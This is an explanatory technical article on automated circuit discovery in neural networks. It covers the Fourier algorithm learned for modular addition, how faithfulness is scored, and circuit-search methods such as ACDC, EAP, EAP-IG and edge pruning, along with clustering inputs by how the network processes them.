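# Automated discovery of learned algorithms in neural networks without prespecified hypotheses

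## What a learned algorithm is and what an automated search is given

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its designers choose how the operations are arranged, and training adjusts the constants in them, called weights, until the network produces the right outputs. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. If that procedure is regular enough to state compactly, it counts as a learned algorithm. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such algorithms from a network's internals.

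*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two directions of work in this field. Some researchers start from a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, while others take the network apart first and then work out what the parts do. Automated discovery without prespecified hypotheses uses software to do much of the work of taking the network apart. A search procedure receives a trained network and some data, but no statement of the algorithm, and returns candidate structure for people to examine. This is useful because networks often learn methods nobody would have proposed. For example, a person adding hours on a clock face counts round the dial, but a small transformer that learned the same kind of sum used sines and cosines, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

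### The parts of a transformer

Transformers are the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a table of weights called the embedding turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, a running total that passes through every layer. Each layer holds an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both read the running total and add their own output to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer $\ell$ computes

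$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus all the outputs added so far. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as the property that lets researchers separate one component's contribution from another's.

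An attention module contains several heads. For each token position, a head computes how much to draw on other positions, then moves a transformed copy of what is there to that position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each possible output, and the output with the highest logit is the prediction. The activations, which are the vectors that layers and components produce, change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

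Many neurons respond strongly to several things with nothing obvious in common, a property called polysemanticity. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. For example, two neurons can represent three features as arrows from the centre of a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, so a threshold at zero picks out the right feature. Each neuron takes part in more than one feature, so neither stands for a single concept. The scheme works as long as features are rare. If all three are present at once, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

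Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. Researchers also dispute how badly individual neurons fail as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They compared ordinary neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, making the neuron circuit as small as one built from the learned features. Circuits found using activations inside the MLP, before its second matrix mixes them, were about a hundred times smaller than those found using the MLP's output.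 The researchers conjecture that the nonlinear function favours representations that line up with single neurons because it acts on each neuron separately.

### A network that learned modular addition

The standard worked example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and began to answer the rest correctly only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

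The finished network places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$; the embedding turns $a$ into the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$. The attention and MLP layers then add the two angles, $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$, by way of the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

and its partner for the sine. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$, which gives

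$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed positive sizes. Each cosine peaks when its angle is a whole number of turns, and that happens only at the correct remainder. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a three-hour meeting that starts at 10. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock. Each possible answer is scored by the cosine of its angle from this sum, so 1 scores cos 0° = 1, and its neighbours 12 and 2 score cos 30° = 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is a step of 150 degrees, widens this gap. The right answer scores 1 again and the neighbours score −0.87, so the totals are 2 for the right answer and 0 for each neighbour. The closest wrong answers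 are now 3 and 11, each with a total of 1. With 113 numbers, the closest wrong answer on any single circle scores only about 0.0015 less than the right one. Using five circles, each with a different frequency, widens the gap because a wrong answer would have to score close to 1 on all five to come near the right answer's total.

Nobody was looking for this when Tom Lieberum, working on an early version of the set-up, noticed that quantities inside the network rise and fall periodically as the input number grows. Because of this periodicity, he and his coauthors applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. They also multiplied together the matrices that map neurons to logits and found that the product needs only ten directions,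 a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Projecting the neurons' activations onto those directions gave $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, with between 93% and 98% of the variance explained. When they examined the neurons individually, 433 of the 512 fitted a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the neurons' activations and measured the change in the loss, the error that training minimises. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, but it took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this and think that larger models will need automated analysis. The work also depended on people recognising a wave and remembering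 the right trigonometric identity.

### Parts, variables and programs

This example contains three findings. The first is a list of parts, the neurons and connections that produce the behaviour. The second is the set of variables those parts encode, here the sine and cosine of an angle that stands for $a+b$. The third is the program, the rule that builds the angle and turns it into an answer. A method can find any of these without the others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, grades the search for parts and the search for variables on separate tracks, and neither track requires a method to supply the program.

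Knowing the variables does not settle the program. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer and the other had its attention held constant. Both placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary one added angles as described above, which the authors call the Clock algorithm. The other averaged the two points and then worked out which slice of the disc the midpoint fell in, hence Pizza. For a single frequency the two give different logits:

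$$Q_{\mathrm{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\mathrm{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The effect of the extra factor can be checked on the 12-hour dial, where 6+7 and 10+3 both make 1. The Clock formula gives that answer a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza formula gives it 0.97 for 6+7 but only 0.26 for 10+3, because 10 and 3 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint falls near the centre. When single circles were isolated in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The circles alone would not have revealed a difference between the two networks.

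The algorithm also does not determine how the computation is spread across neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 and measured how widely the computation spreads over a layer of 256 neurons. Standard training concentrated it in the equivalent of about 154 neurons. Evening out the strength of the learning signal that each neuron receives raised this to about 254. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, and the paper's checks found the same Fourier algorithm in both cases.

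He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how so many neurons can compute one sum together. In their two-layer networks, each neuron follows a single frequency with its own offset, and alone it gives a noisy, biased signal. The offsets of neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so much of the noise cancels when the output layer adds the neurons up. They compare this to a majority vote. No single neuron computes $a+b$, and a list of the neurons alone would not show how the network gets the answer.

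People can disagree about when two programs are the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats Clock and Pizza as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers.

The term "low-dimensional" is often used in papers in this area, but its meaning depends on the kind of finding. For parts, it means a small subgraph containing few of the network's components and connections. For variables, it means a few directions in activation space, such as ten out of 512 in the network of Nanda and colleagues. For a program, it means a short description. That network's full table of logits has 113³ entries, about 1.44 million, and a formula with five fitted coefficients accounts for 95% of their variance. Structure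 that is compact in one of these senses may not be compact in the others. In the evened-out network of Sager and colleagues, a search for a small set of neurons would return nearly the whole layer, whereas a search for a few directions might succeed.

### Ablation, patching and the faithfulness score

The usual way to check any such finding is to change something inside the network and watch the output. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on some other input. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, the test set that Arora and colleagues used includes the sentence openings "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". A researcher can run the model on the plural opening but replace one head's output with its output on the singular one. If the model's preference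 moves towards "is", that output carries information about grammatical number. Patching inserts only values the component really produces, unlike zero ablation.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, on someone's claim, carries out a behaviour. To score one, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure what remains. Let $m$ be the measure, typically the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Write $G$ for the full network, $C$ for the circuit and $\varnothing$ for the network with every component ablated. The faithfulness of the circuit is

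$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the preference for "are" over "is" measures 3.0 in the full model, 0.2 in the fully ablated model, and 2.6 in the circuit. Then $f = 2.4/2.8 \approx 0.86$, so the circuit recovers 86% of the preference that ablation removes. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of it, and 1 means it matches the full model. Arora and colleagues also measure completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. For this test, a lower score is better. If a preference of 0.5 remains, the score is 0.3/2.8, or about 0.11.

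A faithfulness score can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one of its circuits, meaning the circuit showed the measured preference far more strongly than the whole model. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push the other way. Mueller and colleagues therefore distinguish two aims. A higher score is better for finding the components that help a behaviour, but the target is 1 for explaining the algorithm the network actually runs, including its counterproductive parts.

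The ablation method also affects the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored a well-known hand-built circuit for indirect object identification, the task of naming who receives something in a sentence about two people. Using values from other inputs instead of averages lowered the score, and ablating connections instead of components changed it again. A faithfulness figure quoted without its ablation method is therefore hard to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses averages and acknowledges the standard objections that an average can put the network into states it would never otherwise enter and can erase variation that the computation needs. It defends averaging on the grounds that it yields more complete circuits than patching does.

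### How much a search still presupposes

A person had to choose those sentences and decide to measure the contrast between "are" and "is". Mueller and colleagues accept that the counterfactual input and the measure largely define the task. Sharkey and colleagues criticize circuit searches because their tasks are human concepts. The automated part of the work finds a subgraph for a task that a person has already defined, and people still have to explain what the subgraph does.

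Methods differ in how much of a hypothesis they need in advance. A probe, which is a classifier trained to read a labelled property from activations, can find only properties that someone has labelled. A circuit search needs a task but no proposal about how the network solves it. Arora and colleagues specified even less when they repeated their search without paired sentences, on the grounds that for many behaviours nobody knows which pairs to write. Their measure still compared the two verb forms, so they still specified part of the hypothesis.

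The choice of units can hide an algorithm. Networks learn modular multiplication as well as addition, but earlier analyses of multiplication found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong transform. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed base, so numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, and both 3⁵ and 12 leave remainder 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain and the clock algorithm reappears. A search that used ordinary waves as its units would have missed this structure.

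Methods that learn their own units avoid this problem but make other assumptions. Sparse autoencoders assume that concepts are represented linearly, as directions in activation space, and that few of them are active at once. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds in general, because some known representations are not linear and, with enough optimisation pressure, the sparsest description is no longer the most understandable. Some subspace methods are closer to hypothesis-driven methods because they also require a small causal model for the network to match.

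The table lists what each family of methods typically needs in addition to the network.

| Family | Data | Output measure | Units | Sparsity or rank assumption | Program primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit search among components | A task dataset, often with counterfactual pairs | Yes, such as a logit difference | Heads, MLPs or neurons, and their connections | A small subgraph is enough | None |
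| Grouping inputs by processing | A pool of inputs to sort | Only when comparing effects on the output | The internal quantities to compare | A modest number of groups | None |
| Learned features | A broad sample of activations; a task or prompt for tracing | Reconstruction error in training; a logit or similar for tracing | Dictionary directions at chosen layers | Few features active at once | None |
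| Subspace search | Usually a task dataset | Yes, to test what the subspace does | Directions in a chosen activation space | A few directions are enough | None |
| Splitting the weights | Inputs that exercise the network broadly | Match to the original network's output | Simple pieces of weight matrices, often rank one | Each input needs few pieces | None |
| Program extraction | Inputs and the network's answers | Agreement with those answers | The variables or states a program may use | A short program exists | Yes, the permitted operations |

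## Searching for a circuit among the network's own components

A circuit search treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input embedding and the output logits. Because the residual stream carries each component's output to all later ones, an edge runs from each node to every later one. GPT-2 small, the 2019 language model that researchers use for most of this work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. Each head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine how much the head draws on each position, and the value is what it copies. A head in the first layer can read only the embedding, so it has three incoming edges. A head in the last layer has 144 nodes before it and therefore 432 incoming edges.

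To remove an edge, researchers change what the receiving component gets along it. They pair a clean prompt, such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", with a corrupted one in which the start year is 1701. Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. Node $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1-i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right],$$

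where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for a removed edge. If every $i_{uv}$ is 1, this is the full model reading the clean prompt. If every one is 0, the model behaves as though it had read the corrupted prompt. The aim is to find a setting with few ones that keeps the output close to the full model's. There are $2^{32{,}491}$ possible settings, so every method needs a shortcut.

### Testing edges one at a time

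Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities of the full model $G$ and those of the candidate circuit $H$:

$$D(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_y p_G(y)\,\log\frac{p_G(y)}{p_H(y)}.$$

This is 0 when the two agree. If the full model is certain of an answer and the circuit gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 0.69. The algorithm runs as follows:

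1. Start with the complete graph as $H$ and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. At the output node, take one incoming edge $e$, remove it, and run the network on the prompts.
3. If $D(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back towards the input.

On the task of completing a year span, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which people had already found by hand.

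A made-up example with four edges shows how much depends on $\tau$. Suppose that removing edge A raises the divergence by 0.50 and removing D raises it by 0.05. Edges B and C carry the same information, so removing either one alone costs 0.02, but removing both costs 0.30. The effects otherwise add up. Testing in the order A, B, C, D gives these results:

| Threshold | Edges kept | Final divergence |
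|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| 0.03 | A, C, D | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | A, C | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | A | 0.35 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the search removes edge B because C still provides the same information, then keeps C because removing it would add 0.28. The resulting circuit therefore omits an edge that has the same function as one it includes. If the search tested C before B, the circuit would contain B instead. Conmy and colleagues report that the order of testing changed the outcome in one of their experiments. At a threshold of 0.4, the search removes both edges, and the circuit loses the information they carried.

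Scoring each edge separately against the intact network works worse for such pairs. A scores 0.50, D 0.05, and B and C 0.02 each, so a two-edge circuit built from the top scores contains A and D. Its divergence is 0.30, compared with 0.07 for A and C. This matters in practice because, as Barez and colleagues note, many behaviours in real models run along several redundant pathways.

### Estimating every edge from one gradient

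ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those tests with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). Its score for an edge is

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L,$$

where $L$ is the loss, usually the task measure with its sign reversed, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The score multiplies the change that patching would make by the slope of the loss at the starting point. The input of $v$ is a sum, so all edges into it share one gradient, and a single backward pass supplies the gradients for the whole graph. The method therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. It then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

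EAP's scores only roughly estimate the effect of patching each edge. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the measured effects and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. EAP also cannot use KL divergence as its loss. The divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

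Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem of flat gradients with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words matter to a prediction. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over $m$ blends of the corrupted and clean input embeddings, $x'$ and $x$:

$$s_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

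With $m=1$, this is plain EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$. The blended inputs give KL divergence a usable gradient, so the method works with that loss too.

Averaging can also detect redundant edges that EAP misses. In a simplified case, B and C each add 1 to a quantity $q$ on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is $q$ capped at 1. On the clean prompt $q$ is 2 and the slope is zero, so EAP scores both edges at zero. Patching either edge alone also misses them, because it lowers $q$ only to 1 and the output does not change. If $q$ changes in proportion to the blend, EAP-IG measures the slope at $q$ values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each edge gets their average, a score of magnitude 0.4. EAP-IG detects the edges because blending changes both at once. Real networks may not behave this simply.

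Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and the gap was widest on subject-verb agreement. On that task, EAP missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges. Removing these heads left its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. But on indirect object identification, EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits built from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

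### Training a gate on every edge

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, let each $i_{uv}$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that it acts as a gate mixing the clean and corrupted signals. They freeze the model's weights and train the gates by gradient descent on

$$\mathcal{L} = D(G\,\|\,C) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2.$$

Here $C$ is the gated model, $s$ is the fraction of edges removed, and $t$ is a target fraction that rises during training. Training also adjusts the coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to keep $s$ near $t$. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 turns each gate fully on or off.

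Training takes account of combinations because each gate's gradient depends on the current state of all the others. In the four-edge example, suppose the sparsity term is a fixed penalty of 0.1 per edge. Keeping A and C gives a total of 0.07 + 0.2 = 0.27, the lowest possible, while keeping A and D gives 0.50. Keeping A and B also gives 0.27. The penalty doesn't reward keeping both redundant edges, so the resulting circuit still omits one of them.

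Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates, removing 96.6% of the edges each time. With 200 examples, edge pruning took 46 minutes and reached a divergence of 0.25. ACDC took more than five hours and reached 0.92, which is worse than choosing at random between the two names in the sentence. EAP took 21 seconds and reached 3.47. With 100,000 examples, edge pruning was the fastest because its number of training steps was held fixed. It took 51 minutes, while EAP took more than three hours. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

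The table gives the cost of each method for one batch of prompts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One per edge tested | None |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, with $m=5$ | About 6 | 5 |
| Edge pruning | A few per training step | One per training step |

Edge pruning also needs more memory, since it must store every component's output separately instead of keeping a running total. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 high-end GPUs to run it on CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.87 million edges. They found a circuit of 1,041 edges that scored 79.25% at evaluating true-or-false expressions from an instruction, compared with 82% for the full model. Barez and colleagues warn that trained gates introduce randomness and sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate. Bhaskar and colleagues report very similar sparsity and faithfulness from different random starts,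 although two circuits can match on both measures and still contain different edges.

### Learning how to search

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL* (May 2026), Khadka asks whether a program can learn to search once and then reuse the skill. The program is a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and reward. It searches GPT-2 small after EAP-IG has cut the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. One forward pass then measures the faithfulness of what is left.

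The reward is the change in

$$\Phi = \left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - 5\,\max(0,\ f^* - f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $f$ is the faithfulness and $f^*$ is a target set for each behaviour. Cutting 300 edges earns 0.1, and letting faithfulness fall 0.02 below the target loses 0.1. Faithfulness here is $1 - D/D_{\mathrm{cut}}$, with $D_{\mathrm{cut}}$ the divergence when every edge is gone.

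Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours: four variants each of indirect object identification, year spans and Python documentation. The agent then searched for circuits behind seven new behaviours, first without further training and then after a short period of extra training on each one. The table compares some of its circuits with those of the earlier methods. The target was a faithfulness of at least 0.9. The EAP-IG column uses a greedy selection of edges scored by logit difference. The last three behaviours in the table were new to the agent, and their figures were measured after the extra training.

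| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (passes) | EAP-IG: edges | MechRL: edges (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Year span | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | Short of 0.9 at 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |
| Capital of a country | 113, reaching only 0.72 (5,171) | Short of 0.9 at 3,000 | 650, reaching 0.89 (2,364) |

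ACDC found the smaller circuit for nine of the ten behaviours compared, though the comparison is imperfect because the agent's circuits were often more faithful than required. Khadka acknowledges that the agent neither uses the least compute nor finds the smallest circuits. The pass counts in the table also leave out about 600,000 forward passes for the original training and about 40,000 for the extra training on each new behaviour. That extra training alone takes more passes than ACDC uses. Without it, the agent uses roughly 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC, so the savings would offset the original training after about 100 behaviours.

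Khadka offers better evidence that the agent learned something reusable. Agents trained from scratch on each of the seven new behaviours, for more than twice as long as the extra training took, still produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger. The agent also doesn't just copy the EAP-IG ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would be left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. Khadka attributes this to a weak correlation between EAP-IG scores and true causal effects, but Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 with single-edge patching on all six of their tasks. Interactions between edges could explain both findings, since even a perfect single-edge score misses redundant pairs.

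### Current practice

Researchers still use the methods of 2023 and 2024, and usually start with gradient scores. CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offers thirteen search algorithms and recommends EAP-IG as the default. Ten of the thirteen belong to the EAP family. One of these, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a path that adapts to the model. It takes about twice as much compute as EAP-IG. ACDC remains available for people who want to avoid the gradient approximation and have enough compute to run the passes.

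Barez and colleagues describe other recent methods that change what the graph represents. One variant of EAP follows connections between token positions. Some gate-training methods prune at several scales, from whole blocks down to neurons. An extension of EAP-IG finds a circuit for a single prompt, which suits ordinary user requests because the computation may differ from one request to the next.

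### What the search takes as given

Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset and a measure of success, then decide what counts as a component, and finally patch until only the necessary parts remain. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step.

The contrasting prompts limit what a search can find. A component whose output is the same on both prompts has no effect when patched, so ACDC discards its edges at any threshold above zero. In the year-span task, this would exclude a component that signals only that a year should come next, even if the answer depends heavily on it. The resulting circuit explains why the model responds differently to 1741 and 1701, but does not fully explain how it completes the sentence. Two of CircuitKIT's methods need only clean prompts. One trains a mask that limits how much information passes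 through each component, and the other splits every activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and tracks both forward through the network. Both methods still need a task, and if the network uses different mechanisms for different examples of that task, a search over the whole dataset merges them into one graph.

The output measure also affects which components the search finds. GPT-2 small has attention heads that make the correct name less likely in indirect object identification. ACDC missed these heads when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

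Fixed units can make a mechanism look more spread out than it is. Khadka had to leave out induction, the well-studied behaviour of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, because the candidate set did not contain a faithful circuit until it included about 16,000 edges, half the graph. An edge search cannot show whether induction really is that diffuse in GPT-2 small or whether heads and whole MLPs are the wrong pieces for describing it.

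### Why a subgraph is not an algorithm

An edge in a circuit means that one component's output affects another in a way that matters to the task. It does not specify what the output represents or how the receiving component uses it. In the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues, a search over heads and MLPs could at best return a path from the embedding through the attention heads and the MLP to the logits. This path contains no angles or cosines, and it describes both networks that use the Clock algorithm and networks that use the Pizza algorithm.

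Researchers needed further study to learn that early components of the year-span circuit respond to the start year and later ones raise the scores of larger numbers. Working out what components do becomes harder as circuits grow. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a small region of their 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B and formed a conjecture about what it does. They left a full account to future work and cautioned that even a circuit that reproduces the model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them.

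## Grouping inputs by how the network processes them

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out that an ordinary circuit search has an unstated hypothesis built into it, namely that the network handles every example of a task in the same way. The hypothesis enters through an average. Methods such as EAP-IG compute a score $s(e;x_i)$ for each edge $e$ on each example $x_i$, then rank the edges by

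$$\bar{s}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e;x_i).$$

Take a made-up task with six examples and a network with two edges, X and Y:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of X | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Score of Y | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This network answers the first three examples mostly through edge X and the last three mostly through edge Y. A network that relied on both edges equally for every example would have the same averages. The search keeps both edges in either case, and the circuit is perfectly faithful, so the result doesn't show that this network uses two mechanisms.

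### Two tasks in one circuit

To test whether this happens in real models, Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed tasks. One mixture combined sums such as "10 + 50 =" with entity binding, in which the prompt lists objects in lettered boxes and the model must name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and scored each circuit on new prompts from both tasks.

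| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Almost all of its edges (98%) appear in at least one single-task circuit, with 28% in both, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, and 55% only in the entity-binding one. Its faithfulness scores don't show that it combines parts of the two circuits.

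The mixing doesn't always happen. When Rai and colleagues repeated the experiment with plain EAP, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect captured only arithmetic. Across all their mixtures, mixing occurred for all ten task pairs with EAP-IG and seven of nine with EAP. It doesn't require an even split of prompts between the tasks. In GPT-2 small, they mixed indirect object identification with continuing a repeated list. Once indirect object identification made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit built for that task alone.

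### Different mechanisms within one task

Even inputs with the same task label might be processed by different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the number of items, the wording or the kind of name while keeping the relation between question and answer. For example, one variant of indirect object identification replaces "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y".

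They found a circuit $C_i$ for each variant $i$ and tested it on the prompts $D_j$ of another variant. The shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the 200 test prompts for each variant. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred both ways, 86 transferred one way, and 7 transferred neither way.

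One-way transfer is hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scores 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. But the last box's circuit scores at least as well on questions about the first box as the first box's own circuit does. This could mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that the two are distinct and share some parts.

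The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them involve switching from names to letters, one in each model, and three others involve the last box in a list. Some of these failures are marginal. For the fourth and last boxes in Qwen, the smaller shortfall was 5.9 percentage points against a floor of just over 5. The floor also accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for the possibility that a second search on fresh examples might have found a different circuit.

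### Clustering the examples before the search

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to group the examples first and run an ordinary circuit search on each group. Their main version, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Run EAP-IG on each example separately and collect the edge scores into a vector, which has tens of thousands of entries for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama.
2. Turn the vector into ones and zeros by marking the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score.
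3. Compress each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most.
4. Sort the examples into $K$ groups with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of $K$ centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
5. Find one circuit per group, then score every circuit on held-out examples from all the groups.

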